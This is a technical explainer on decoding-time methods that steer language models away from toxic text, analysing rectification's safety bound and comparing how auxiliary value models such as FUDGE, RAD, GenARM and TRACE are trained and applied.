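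An earlier form of the softer condition appears in the medical paper, where Fatemi and colleagues note that if the learned value of a dead-end reaches only −β instead of −1, the guarantee weakens to π ≤ 1 − βλ. In that paper β measures an error in learning, while in the language version it measures real uncertainty about how a text will end.

### The best continuation and the likely one

Q* assumes the best possible choices after the current token. That is a demanding assumption in medicine, but real dead-ends still exist there because some patients will die whatever their doctors do. A writer has far more control, since almost any unfinished text has some harmless continuation. Q* takes that continuation into account even if the base model would almost never generate it.

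Cao and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the opening "The cabbie then drives away yelling:", followed by a quotation mark. The model continued with a death threat and an insult, and Perspective gave the text a toxicity score of 96 percent. The researchers then let the model write the first few words of the threat before switching on rectification. The result scored 5 percent when they switched it on after "I'm going to" and 44 percent when they did so after "I'm going to kill".

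If these scores are taken as probabilities, the best continuation after "I'm going to" has at most a 5 percent risk of being toxic. Q* is therefore at least −0.05, and the limit on the probability of the token "to" would be at least 95 percent, which would barely restrict it. Yet the base model's most likely continuation was almost certain to be toxic. For text, then, Q* mostly shows whether a harmless ending exists, but a detoxification method has to account for whether the base model is likely to write one.

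The definition of a β-dead-end is slightly ambiguous. Its wording, that a bad ending "is bound to happen" with a certain probability, suggests that no choice of later tokens could lower that probability, and the proof for Q* requires this reading. But Cao and colleagues also say that β covers the randomness of sampling. On that reading, whether a text is a β-dead-end depends on which model continues it, and Q* could be close to zero even when the model nearly always writes something toxic.

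In practice, the method uses the value of an ordinary policy instead. This value, Q^π(s, a), is minus the probability of a bad ending if a follows s and the policy π generates the rest. Cao and colleagues train their auxiliary model to estimate this value for the policy that generated the training texts. Those texts were sampled from a language model, so the estimate reflects what such a model usually generates.

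### What the second theorem allows

The second theorem justifies this substitution. It holds for any function Q that meets three requirements:

- In a β-dead-end, Q is −β or lower for every action.
- Q for an action is never higher than the expected immediate reward plus the best value of Q available in the next state.
- Q is never positive.

If all three requirements hold, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a) still satisfies the security condition. The second requirement limits Q by the values of the next states, weighted by their probability. β-dead-ends and toxic endings each have a value of −β or lower, and the third requirement prevents any other state from contributing a positive value that would offset them. Q is therefore at most −β(P + F), and the first proof still applies because it relied only on this bound.

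The exact value of any policy meets the requirements. It can't be positive, because the only rewards are −1 and 0. It meets the second requirement because a policy's future value is an average over its possible next actions, which can't be higher than the value of the best one. It also meets the first, on the strict reading of a β-dead-end, because no policy can do better than the best possible one. On the looser reading, the condition for Q^π follows directly, because if the policy's own chance of a bad ending is at least β in every state that counts toward P or F, its total risk is at least β(P + F).

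The theorem thus allows values that are too low. These make the limit stricter than necessary, which is safe in the theorem's sense. For states that are not β-dead-ends, the values can also be fairly inaccurate, provided they meet the second and third requirements.

A neural network doesn't automatically meet these requirements. Clipping its training targets to between −1 and 0 helps with the third, but nothing ensures that the network recognises every β-dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn that the second requirement may fail if a network overestimates even some values, and say that this requirement needs further scrutiny whenever a network supplies the values. The theorem therefore supports using the true value of an ordinary policy, but it gives no guarantee for any particular trained model, so experiments are needed to show how far the auxiliary model can be trusted.

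### The cost of a stricter limit

Because Q^π is never higher than Q*, the limit 1 + Q^π is never higher than 1 + Q*, and it can be much lower. In the cab driver example, the limit on the probability of continuing toward the threat could be close to zero when it is based on GPT-2 XL's usual behaviour (Q^π), and at least 95 percent when it is based on the best possible continuation (Q*).

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) examines the same problem for agents that switch to a backup policy when in danger. It shows that safe states can look like dead-ends when they are judged by the ordinary policy's value, because that policy handles them badly even though a better one could escape. Its method evaluates danger under the best backup policy, which gives the agent more room to explore.

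Q^π describes what happens when an unsteered model writes the rest of the text, but rectification also steers every later token. Suppose a token has an 80 percent chance of leading to toxic text without steering, and later steering would prevent three quarters of those endings. The real risk is then 20 percent, but the limit on the token's probability is still based on 80 percent. Rectification may therefore steer the text away from a subject when avoiding abusive words later would have been enough.

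The best possible value isn't the right basis for the limit, because later steering is far from perfect. The ideal would be the steered model's value, which lies between the unsteered model's value and the best possible one. But that value changes with the strength of the steering, so the auxiliary model would have to relearn it each time someone adjusted the strength. Cao and colleagues accept the stricter limit set by the unsteered model's value and point out that users can adjust the steering strength in practice.

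### The threshold ε

The main way to adjust it is the threshold ε, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The simplest version would subtract ε from every limit, but then even a token with no risk at all would have a limit of 1 − ε. Cao and colleagues instead use

limit = (1 + Q(s, a) − ε) / (1 − ε),

with negative results counted as zero. A token with no risk keeps a limit of 1. A token whose estimated chance of an acceptable ending is below ε disappears completely. With ε = 0.3, this happens to every token with a risk above 70 percent, and a token with a 50 percent risk has its limit reduced from 0.5 to about 0.29.

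The new limit is never higher than 1 + Q, so the security condition still holds. Every value of ε satisfies the theorem, so the theorem doesn't determine how large ε should be. A high threshold makes the text less natural, and if no candidate token reaches it, there are no tokens left to sample. Partly to avoid this, Cao and colleagues use top-k sampling with their method. Top-p sampling often keeps only a few words with similar meanings, which may all be equally risky.

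### A worked example

Suppose the base model has five candidate tokens with the invented probabilities and values below. The program lowers any probability above its limit, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

| Token | Probability | Q | Limit, ε = 0 | Result, ε = 0 | Limit, ε = 0.3 | Result, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
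| C | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.07 | −0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

Without a threshold, only A is above its limit. The program lowers A's probability from 0.50 to 0.20, which leaves a total of 0.70. Rescaling then divides every probability by 0.70, which raises A's to 0.29, above its limit again.

The same thing happens whenever a limit lowers a token's probability. The total falls below one, and rescaling then raises the token above its limit again, unless that limit is zero. The theorem applies to the final probabilities the model samples from, so its guarantee doesn't hold for these tokens when capping is followed by ordinary rescaling.

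Another weakness is that the method can make the riskiest token more likely. D is the riskiest of the five, but its probability of 0.07 is already below its limit of 0.10, so the program doesn't lower it. Rescaling then raises it to 0.10.

A more careful procedure could keep the guarantee by holding A at 0.20 and D at 0.10 and sharing the remaining 0.70 among the other three tokens in proportion to their original probabilities. This gives B about 0.41, C 0.24 and E 0.05, all below their limits. A solution exists only if the limits add up to at least one. If each of 50 candidates has a 99 percent risk, their limits add up to 0.5, so no set of probabilities can satisfy them all.

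With ε = 0.3, A and D both get zero probability. The other three tokens are below their new limits, so only the rescaling changes their probabilities, and they keep their original proportions. The result is the same as deleting the two risky tokens and ignoring the limits.

In this example, the threshold affects the average risk much more than whether the program meets the guarantee. If the values are correct and the base model writes the rest of the text unsteered, the chance of a toxic ending is 51 percent without intervention, 38 percent with capping and rescaling, and 32 percent with the more careful procedure. With the threshold at 0.3, it falls to 10 percent.

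A policy can satisfy every limit and still be dangerous, because the limits apply to each token separately. Suppose there are 50 candidates, each with a probability of 2 percent. One is harmless, and the other 49 each have a 95 percent chance of leading to toxic text. The limit for each of those 49 is 5 percent, so the program leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the text has a 93 percent chance of becoming toxic even though a harmless token was available. A threshold of 0.3 would remove all 49. The problem is smaller when there are only 25 treatments to choose from than in a language model, where many tokens often lead to similar outcomes and share the probability among them.

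The limits have more effect when the model doesn't sample. With greedy decoding, the base model in the table would choose A, but after capping it would choose B, and the risk would fall from 80 to 10 percent without any threshold. This may be why the limits alone did fairly well in one of Cao and colleagues' tests, which used beam search, a method that follows the few most probable continuations. On openings that reliably lead to toxic text, the limits alone (ε = 0) cut GPT-2 XL's toxic share from 61 to 31 percent, and adding a threshold of ε = 0.3 cut it to 10 percent.

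### Lowering to the limit or multiplying by it

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a program can satisfy it in more than one way before rescaling. It can lower any probability above its limit to that limit, as in the table, or it can multiply each probability by its limit. The product never exceeds the limit because no probability is greater than one. The idea of a cap suggests the first method, but *Successor Features for Efficient Multi-Subject Controlled Text Generation* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, describes rectification as adjusting probabilities "proportionally", which fits the second at least as well.

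Without a threshold, the two versions give different results. Multiplying and rescaling would give the five tokens probabilities of about 0.20, 0.46, 0.29, 0.01 and 0.04, with an average risk of 25 percent instead of 38. D would fall from 0.07 to 0.01, whereas capping raised it to 0.10. Multiplication affects every token with any risk, however small its probability, and has the same form as GeDi's formula with an exponent of 1. It still doesn't quite preserve the guarantee, because A is at 0.203, just above its limit.

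With ε = 0.3, multiplication and capping give nearly the same result. Multiplication gives B, C and E probabilities of 0.58, 0.38 and 0.04, while capping gives 0.58, 0.35 and 0.07. Once the threshold has removed the riskiest tokens, the remaining ones have high limits, so it matters little whether the program multiplies by those limits or uses them as caps.

The follow-up paper gives some evidence of how the condition works in practice. It steers GPT-2 toward positive text, treating a negative ending as the bad outcome. On openings that usually lead to negative text, its method produced positive text 47 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for DExperts. On neutral openings, its method reached 82 percent and DExperts 95 percent. Cao and colleagues attribute this to how the security condition works. That is plausible if the condition mainly limits high-risk tokens, which are less common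 after neutral openings, while DExperts shifts probabilities even when the risk is moderate. But the original form of rectification reached 93 percent on the same neutral openings, so the condition can't be the whole explanation. The follow-up method also uses a simpler, linear model of the value, which makes its estimates less exact.

### Several kinds of harm

A user may want to limit all the kinds of harm that Perspective scores separately. In the follow-up paper, Cao and colleagues learn a value for each kind and use the lowest to set the token's limit, so that the combined limit is at least as strict as the limit for each kind of harm. Averaging the values could make the limit too loose. For example, if a token has a 90 percent chance of leading to a threat and no risk of six other harms, the average value is about −0.13, which would raise the limit from 0.10 to 0.87.

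Taking the lowest value satisfies the condition for each harm separately, but not for the chance that at least one of them occurs. If a token carries seven independent risks of 10 percent each, the chance of at least one harm is 52 percent, so the limit should be 0.48, but the lowest single value gives 0.90. The real gap is smaller because kinds of toxicity tend to occur together. A user who wants to avoid all seven equally would do better to train one value on texts that count as bad if they contain any of them, but could then no longer switch individual kinds on and off while the model writes.

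## How is the risk of an unfinished text learned?

Every limit in rectification depends on the probability that an unfinished text will turn out toxic. No dataset contains this probability, because annotators and toxicity classifiers judge finished texts. A 20-token comment comes with one label, but it has 19 unfinished versions, and for each version the auxiliary model has to score the possible next tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

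Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, call the chance of a safe ending under the base model the value of an unfinished text. If V(x) is the value of the text x and V(x, v) its value with token v added, then

V(x) = Σ P(v | x) V(x, v), where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

The value of a text is thus the average of its possible values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities.

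One way to measure the risk of an unfinished text is to let the base model finish it ten times and count the toxic endings. This count is noisy. If the true risk is 20 percent, ten endings will include no toxic one about 11 percent of the time, and four or more about 12 percent of the time. The method is also slow, since generating ten endings of 20 tokens for each of 20 candidates takes 4,000 tokens for every token kept. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, criticise earlier methods for the computation needed to complete a response for every candidate. Most methods therefore train a small model in advance, on many finished texts, to estimate the risk.

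### The training data for rectification

To score finished texts, rectification's developers first trained a classifier on comments from Jigsaw's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge. The classifier is based on BERT, a language model that reads a whole text at once. It classified 96.1 percent of held-out comments correctly, but most comments are non-toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would also do well. More than 96 percent of its scores were above 0.9 or below 0.1, so the developers converted them into a reward of −1 for scores above 0.5 and 0 for the rest. The auxiliary model inherits whatever this classifier misses. Only 0.3 percent of the challenge's comments are threats, and the developers suspect this is why rectification was worse at preventing threats than some other methods.

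The openings came from Civil Comments, a collection of 1.8 million online comments. Only 5.9 percent of these are toxic, so the developers discarded 90 percent of the non-toxic ones, which raised the toxic share to just under 40 percent. They kept the first 11 tokens of each remaining comment and had a language model write ten continuations of up to 20 tokens. The BERT classifier scored all ten, and the developers kept only the most and least toxic. This gave them 312,000 training texts.

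Discarding clean comments shouldn't distort the estimates, because it changes which openings are in the data but not how the language model continues a given opening. Keeping only the most and least toxic of an opening's ten continuations does distort them. Suppose each continuation has a 10 percent chance of being toxic. At least one of the ten will then be toxic 65 percent of the time, but all ten almost never will be. About a third of the kept texts are therefore toxic, and the estimated risk is 33 percent instead of 10. By the same arithmetic, a true risk of 90 percent would be estimated as 67 percent, and only risks near 50 percent would be estimated accurately.

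The selection also distorts the risk of individual tokens. After the opening with a 10 percent risk, it multiplies the odds of a toxic ending by a little over four, provided that it depends only on whether a continuation is toxic. A token with a true risk of 50 percent would then appear to have a risk of 81 percent, and a threshold of ε = 0.3 would remove it. The selection mostly preserves the ranking of tokens by risk, and it helps training by giving the network both a toxic and a clean ending for many openings. But the threshold no longer corresponds to a real probability, so users have to set it by trial and error. The theorems behind rectification still hold when the risk is overstated, but the selection understates it for openings with a risk above 50 percent.

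### Passing the label back through the text

The auxiliary model is a GPT-2 small, with about 120 million parameters, adapted to read the text once and give a value Q for every possible next token. The developers trained it with a rule called SARSA, short for state, action, reward, state, action. Let a be a token that follows the text s in the training data, and let a′ be the token that follows the resulting longer text s′. Training minimises the average of δ², where

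δ = r + clip(Q′(s′, a′), −1, 0) − Q(s, a).

The reward r is −1 if a completes a toxic text and 0 otherwise. Q′ is the value from an older copy of the network, and "clip" replaces values below −1 with −1 and values above 0 with 0. At the last token there is no a′, so the target for Q is the reward.

The label spreads backwards from the last token. In a toxic text, that token gets a value near −1, which becomes the target for the token before it, and so on back to the start. When similar texts end differently, the squared error pulls the value toward the average. If a token leads to values of −1 in half the texts and 0 in the other half, its value settles at −0.5. SARSA thus approximates the weighted average in the formula for V, using only the token that actually comes next in each text.

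A network that computes its own training targets can amplify its errors. Clipping limits this by keeping every target within the possible range. The older copy, called a target network, changes less often than the network in training, which keeps the targets steady between changes.

Standard Q-learning would replace Q′(s′, a′) with the highest value of any possible next token. For text, this would hide the risk of every token except the last. Even a correct maximum would usually be close to 0 (no risk), as with Q*. Errors would push it higher, because the training data contain only one or two of the 50,000 possible tokens after any particular text, and the values of the others are little more than guesses. If those guesses had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest of 50,000 would be about 0.85 too high, enough to raise a true value of −0.8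 to 0.

SARSA avoids this by using a token that actually occurred, so rectification learns the value of an ordinary policy instead of the best possible value. Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, also tested ILQL, an algorithm that aims for the best possible value. ILQL worked, but less well than their own method, which estimates the value of the base model's ordinary behaviour.

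### Giving every unfinished text the final label

A simpler approach is to give every beginning of a labelled text the label of the whole. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier this way. A toxic comment of 20 tokens becomes 20 toxic examples, from the first token alone to the full comment. A first token like "the" also begins clean comments, so it appears in training with both labels. The classifier's error is smallest when it predicts the share of texts with a given beginning that turned out toxic, which is the probability the method needs.

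Yang and Klein tested whether such a classifier can plan ahead by having GPT-2 Medium write the second line of the closing couplet in each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The line had to keep the metre, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. They trained three small networks, one for each condition, on 10 million passages written by GPT-2 Medium, which contained essentially no correct couplets. FUDGE met all three conditions 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for a fine-tuned model and 0 for PPLM, the method that changes hidden states. In one couplet it wrote "pretty" before "clear", so that "clear" fell on the tenth syllable and rhymed with "fear". Two of the networks also received the number of syllables left, and a toxicity classifier gets no such help. Still, the result makes it more plausible that a small model can learn to look several words ahead if its training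 requires it.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, apply the same idea to toxicity. Their method, RAD, fine-tunes GPT-2 small on 2 million comments that people had rated for toxicity. For a comment of l tokens with rating y, the loss is

L = Σ t (r(t) − y)² / (l(l + 1)/2),

where r(t) is the prediction after t tokens. In a comment of 20 tokens, the complete text counts 20 times as much as the first token, which tells the model little about how the comment will end.

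RAD predicts average toxicity rather than the chance of crossing a threshold, because its ratings are numbers between 0 and 1. A token that always leads to mild rudeness rated 0.4 gets the same score as one that leads half the time to abuse rated 0.8 and otherwise to clean text. With rectification's rewards, the first token would carry no risk and the second a 50 percent risk.

Using the final label directly keeps the network's own errors out of the targets, but the targets are noisy because an early token's label depends on everything written after it. Value-augmented sampling, the method of Han and colleagues, compromises with TD(λ), which mixes the final reward with the network's estimates at later points in the text. With λ = 1 only the final reward counts, as in FUDGE, and with λ = 0 only the next estimate counts, as in rectification. Han and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.95. At that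 value, in the usual form of the rule, the final reward makes up 38 percent of the target for a token 20 places before the end and less than 1 percent for a token 100 places before it.

In their tests, switching to λ = 0 made summaries slightly worse, and a version with λ = 1 did worse than the mixture in a chat task. Because the drop with λ = 0 was small and rectification is trained on short texts, using λ = 0 probably isn't a major weakness of the method.

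### Reward models for complete responses

Many developers already have a reward model, trained on human preferences to judge complete responses. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) uses such a reward signal to guide decoding. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes the greedy version and uses it with 25 candidates. The program appends each of the 25 most likely tokens to the text, scores each result with the reward model, adds a multiple of that score to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total.

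This requires no new training, but Xu and colleagues object that such a reward model was trained only on complete responses, so its scores for partial ones are inaccurate. Even an accurate score would rate the text as if it ended there. "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed her" contains no rude word, so a toxicity classifier might rate it as fairly harmless whatever is likely to follow. The scores still carry some information, since Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS raised the average reward by about 20 percent over greedy decoding. Einbinder and colleagues note that ARGS can also use a value function as its score, which would remove the problem of rating unfinished text as if it were complete.

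GenARM, the method of Xu and colleagues, instead trains a reward model that gives a score to each token. Its reward for a response y to a prompt x is a sum of log probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is token number t, y_<t stands for the tokens before it, and π_r is a language model trained for this purpose. The training data are pairs of responses, with a label for the one that people preferred. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, training minimises the average of

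−log σ(β_r r(x, y_w) − β_r r(x, y_l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β_r is a fixed setting. The labels don't identify the words that made a response worse. But words that keep appearing in rejected responses get low scores, and a model trained for harmlessness gave low scores to "ignore" and "cruel" and high ones to "respect" and "kind".

Xu and colleagues prove that a model of this form can steer text toward any distribution that an ordinary reward model could. However, the model's scores are log probabilities, so they only compare tokens with one another. If every next token carries a 90 percent risk, a value function gives them all a low value, while GenARM's scores could be the same as if every token were safe. A threshold like ε, which removes tokens based on their absolute risk, therefore can't be used with these scores. *PARM* (2025)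 and *UniARM* (2026) keep GenARM's definition of the reward and extend it to several preferences at once.

### Calculating the average over all continuations

TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, needs no training on unfinished texts. It looks ahead with a hidden Markov model instead of the base model, because the simpler model allows an exact calculation. In a hidden Markov model, the text is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at each step. Each state has its own token probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current one. Weng and colleagues train this model once to imitate the base model. They also learn a weight w(v) between 0 and 1 for every token v, and treat the product of the weights of a text's tokens as the text's chance of being non-toxic.

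Let E_t(z) be the average product of the weights of all tokens after position t, if the model is in state z at that position. At the end of the text it is 1. Before that,

E_t(z) = Σ p(z′ | z) · [Σ p(v | z′) w(v)] · E_t+1(z′),

where the outer sum runs over the possible next states z′ and the inner one over the vocabulary.

Suppose, for example, that a text can be in one of two states, calm or quarrelsome. The average token weight is 1 in the calm state and 0.9 in the quarrelsome state. At each step, a calm text stays calm with probability 0.95, and a quarrelsome text stays quarrelsome with probability 0.8. With one token left, the chance that it adds no toxicity is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 99.5 percent, from the calm state and 92 percent from the quarrelsome state. With 20 tokens left, repeating the calculation gives a 75 percent chance that none of them adds toxicity from the calm state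 and 57 percent from the quarrelsome state.

This calculation takes 20 short steps for 20 tokens. It doesn't depend on the opening, so the program can do it once and store the results. While the base model writes, the program only has to work out how likely each hidden state is after each candidate token. Weng and colleagues found that this added about 10 percent to decoding time, and that adapting the method to a new attribute took seconds because it requires only new weights.

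The answer is exact only for the simplified model. A token has the same weight in every context, so TRACE can assign a high risk to "her" after "he grabbed" only if the hidden states make words with low weights likely to follow. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that qualities like toxicity don't fully break down into separate token weights.

### One run or one for each candidate

The methods differ greatly in how often the auxiliary model has to run.

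| Method | What the score estimates | Source of the training texts | Runs per token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectification | Risk of a toxic ending, distorted by selection | A language model | 1 |
| FUDGE | Chance that the finished text has the wanted quality | Labelled texts, sometimes by the base model | 1 per candidate, usually 200 |
| RAD | Average toxicity of comments that begin this way | People | 1 per candidate, 20 or 50 |
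| Value-augmented sampling | Average reward if the base model writes the rest | The base model | 1 per candidate, often 20 |
| ARGS | Reward if the text ended here | Complete responses | 1 per candidate, for instance 25 |
| GenARM | A token's share of the reward, relative to other tokens | Pairs of complete responses | 1 |
| TRACE | Chance of a non-toxic ending under a simplified model | An imitation of the base model | None, only stored tables |

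Rectification's network has one output for each token in the vocabulary, so a single run scores them all. RAD's network has a single output that rates the text it reads, so it must read each candidate separately. Deng and Raffel reduce the computation by using a model that reads only from left to right and can therefore reuse its earlier calculations. For a continuation of 20 tokens with 20 candidates per step, it processes 400 tokens instead of 4,200, not counting the opening.

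Deng and Raffel estimate that scoring 20 candidates with GPT-2 small takes 3.4 billion arithmetic operations per token. GPT-2 Large needs 1.4 billion, so RAD multiplies the total computation by 3.4. RAD adds only 3 percent to the 129 billion operations that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needs. On the same basis, a single run of GPT-2 small with an output for every token would add less than 20 percent even to GPT-2 Large. Running the auxiliary model once per candidate is therefore practical if it is much smaller than the base model. In Han and colleagues' main experiments the two were the same size, and according to their formula, 20 candidates then take about 21 times as much computation as the base model alone.

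Scoring the whole vocabulary at once is harder to learn, however. Each position in a training text provides a target for only one of the 50,000 outputs. The continuations used to train rectification contain at most about 6 million tokens, or about 125 per vocabulary entry, and common words account for most of them. Han and colleagues tried a network with 32,000 outputs and found that its values for rare tokens were unreliable. Scoring only the base model's most likely tokens helped a lot, and results differed little between cut-offs up to about 2,000 tokens. Estimating one value for the text plus a small correction for each token helped further, but running a separate value network on each candidate still worked better. Rectification's top-k sampling gives it some protection against unreliable values for rare tokens.

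*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion for toxicity. It describes a theoretical limit of single-run models. GPT-2 small summarises a text in 768 numbers, and each token's score is a weighted sum of them, so 50,000 scores can vary in at most 768 independent ways. This could be too few for a rule that allows certain combinations of first name and surname and forbids others. But the paper found that RAD's toxicity scores varied in even fewer ways than the limit allows.

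They then trained a single-run model to imitate RAD. During training they also pushed the corrections for randomly chosen tokens toward zero, so that unfamiliar tokens would score about the same as the text so far. The model closely matched RAD's balance between low toxicity and fluency. A version trained directly on the human ratings was slightly less fluent. A single run therefore seems to be enough for toxicity, at least with this precaution for rare tokens, which rectification's training lacks.

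### How much accuracy matters

Han and colleagues tested whether better estimates lead to better text. They trained value networks on 32,000, 64,000 and 96,000 examples. To check each network's estimates, they had the base model complete partial answers ten times each and compared the average reward with the network's prediction.

| Training examples | Mean squared error | Reward of the steered text |
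|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

The error fell by 21 percent and the reward rose by 43 percent, though not in proportion, since the first 5 percent reduction in error went with more than half of the gain. Three networks are too few to establish a curve, and because the same reward function was used for both training and evaluation, the result doesn't show that people would prefer the text. But it supports the expected direction, and the networks were still improving at the largest size. Han and colleagues got worse results when they steered the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a 1-billion-parameter value network than with a larger one, though GPT-4 still preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones 68 percent of the time.

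### When another writer supplied the continuations

Even a perfectly trained network can misestimate the base model's risk if it learned from text that the base model didn't generate. Suppose that after a certain token, the model that generated the training texts becomes abusive 60 percent of the time and the base model only 5 percent. The network will steer the base model away from a nearly harmless token. If the figures are reversed, it will let a dangerous token through.

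The gap can be large even between versions of the same model, such as the original Llama 3.1 8B and the much less toxic version tuned to follow instructions. A network trained on text from the original would often intervene unnecessarily when used with the tuned version. RAD has a related problem with every base model, because it learns how people finish their comments.

The mismatch seems to do less harm between models that write similarly. Rectification steered GPT-3 with a network trained on text from GPT-2 XL. On the hardest openings, with ε = 0.3, GPT-3's toxic share fell from 54 to 5 percent, a larger proportional reduction than GPT-2 XL's. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-3 used greedy decoding and GPT-2 XL used beam search. Both models learned mainly from web text, so a word that often leads to abuse in one probably does in the other.

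Differences in how models split words into tokens can cause further errors. At the same steering strength, RAD reduced the share of openings that led to toxic text from 26 to 0.5 percent for GPT-2 Large, but only from 21 to 7 percent for LLaMA 7B. Deng and Raffel suggest that LLaMA's different tokens distort the scores of a reward model built on GPT-2, and recommend building the reward model on a small model from the same family as the base model.

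Length matters too, because rectification's network was trained only on continuations of up to 20 tokens. If each stretch of 20 tokens carries an independent 5 percent risk, the risk over 200 tokens is about 40 percent, but the training data reflect only the 5 percent risk in the first 20 tokens.

Generating the training texts with the base model, at the length users will need, avoids most of these errors. Value-augmented sampling trains on texts from the base model, and GPT-4 preferred its summaries to FUDGE's in about 60 percent of comparisons. FUDGE learned from a fixed set of labelled summaries, but it also used a different training target, so the source of the texts may explain only part of the difference. However, each new base model needs its own texts and a newly trained network, whereas rectification was designed to use one network for every model with the same vocabulary.

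## How should a risk estimate change the choice of token?

An auxiliary model estimates how likely each candidate token is to lead to acceptable text, and a program then turns those estimates into new probabilities. Rectification uses the estimates as limits on the token probabilities. Other methods multiply the base model's probabilities by them, put them in an exponent, add them to the base model's scores, or remove every token whose estimate is too low. These rules can produce quite different text from the same estimates.

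As before, V(x, v) is the chance of an acceptable ending after token v if the base model writes the rest. This equals 1 + Q in rectification's notation. The table applies four rules to the five tokens from the dead-end example, assuming that the values of V are exact. The setting λ controls how strongly two of the rules steer.

| Token | Base model | Value V | Multiplication | Exponential tilt, λ = 5 | Whole-text optimum, λ = 5 | Value filter, cut-off 0.3 |
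|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Risk if steering stops here | 51% | | 25% | 11% | 25% | 10% |

### Multiplying by the chance of an acceptable ending

Some of the texts that the base model could write from a given opening are acceptable. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the next token among those texts alone:

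P(v | x, acceptable) = P(v | x) V(x, v) / V(x),

where V(x) is the value of the text so far. Dividing by V(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so the program only has to multiply each probability by the token's value and rescale. Yang and Klein derive FUDGE from this formula.

Using the rule at every step has a much larger effect than using it once. When the formula is multiplied out over all the tokens of a text, the values in between cancel, which leaves

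P_new(text) = P(text) × V(finished text) / V(opening).

A finished text has a value of 1 if it is acceptable and 0 if it is toxic. Toxic texts therefore never appear, and acceptable ones keep their original proportions relative to one another. The result is the same as sampling complete texts from the base model and discarding toxic ones until an acceptable one appears.

For example, 80 percent of the base model's texts after token A are toxic, and multiplication still leaves A with a probability of 20 percent. But the later steps guide the text to one of the acceptable endings, so the final risk is zero.

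Writing whole texts and discarding the unacceptable ones needs no value estimates, but it can be very slow. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the difference in speed between this method and one that uses value estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the text. In one of its examples, each letter is equally likely to be a, b or c, and any c makes the text unacceptable. Only about one in 3,300 texts of 20 letters is acceptable, whereas a program with exact values never writes a c.

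Yang and Klein say FUDGE can't guarantee acceptable text because its classifier only approximates V and the method considers only the 200 most likely tokens. They also choose not to strengthen the steering by scaling the classifier's scores, because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule. GeDi makes this kind of change with its exponent ω. If ω is above 1, it would change the relative probabilities of acceptable texts even if the values were exact, favouring texts that looked safe throughout over those that looked risky for a while.

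### How errors build up

Small errors in the values can add up over a long text. In the example with three letters, suppose the estimates are correct except that they are 10 percent too high whenever the latest letter is a. The program then writes the letter a 52.4 percent of the time instead of 50. Over 100 letters this adds two or three extra a's, well within normal variation. Over 10,000 letters it adds about 240, nearly five standard deviations, so the program almost never writes a text with the right proportion of a's. None of these texts contains a c, however, so errors of this kind only change which acceptable texts the program writes.

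Another example from Rohatgi and colleagues is more worrying for safety. The estimate is correct but one token late, so it reflects a token's effect only after the next token has been added. All candidates for the next token then get the same score, and multiplying their probabilities by it doesn't change how likely each is relative to the others. An auxiliary model that recognised a dangerous word only from the word after it would fail in the same way.

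Their remedy, VGB, either adds a token or removes the latest one at each step, with probabilities that depend on the values and the base model. The program can therefore undo a bad choice even when the warning comes late. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for a broad class of errors this stops the damage from growing with the length of the text. In tests on nested brackets and Python test cases, VGB also matched the intended distribution better than simpler sampling did. However, it needs extra steps, and a chat service that shows text as it is written would have to delete words that users had already seen.

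### Trading value against distance from the base model

Plain multiplication has no setting for strength. A common alternative is to raise the average value while paying a penalty for departing from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution q and the base model's distribution P, it is

KL(q ‖ P) = Σ q(v) log(q(v) / P(v)),

which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, look for the q that maximises

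λ Σ q(v) V(x, v) − KL(q ‖ P).

The solution is the exponential tilt,

q*(v) = P(v | x) exp(λV(x, v)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, take the logarithm of q* and use it to replace V in the objective, which then becomes log Z − KL(q ‖ q*). Z doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is to make q equal to q*.

With λ = 0, the base model's probabilities stay the same. With λ = 5, increasing a token's value by 0.1 raises its odds by 65 percent. As λ grows further, all the probability moves to the token with the highest value, which is C in the table.

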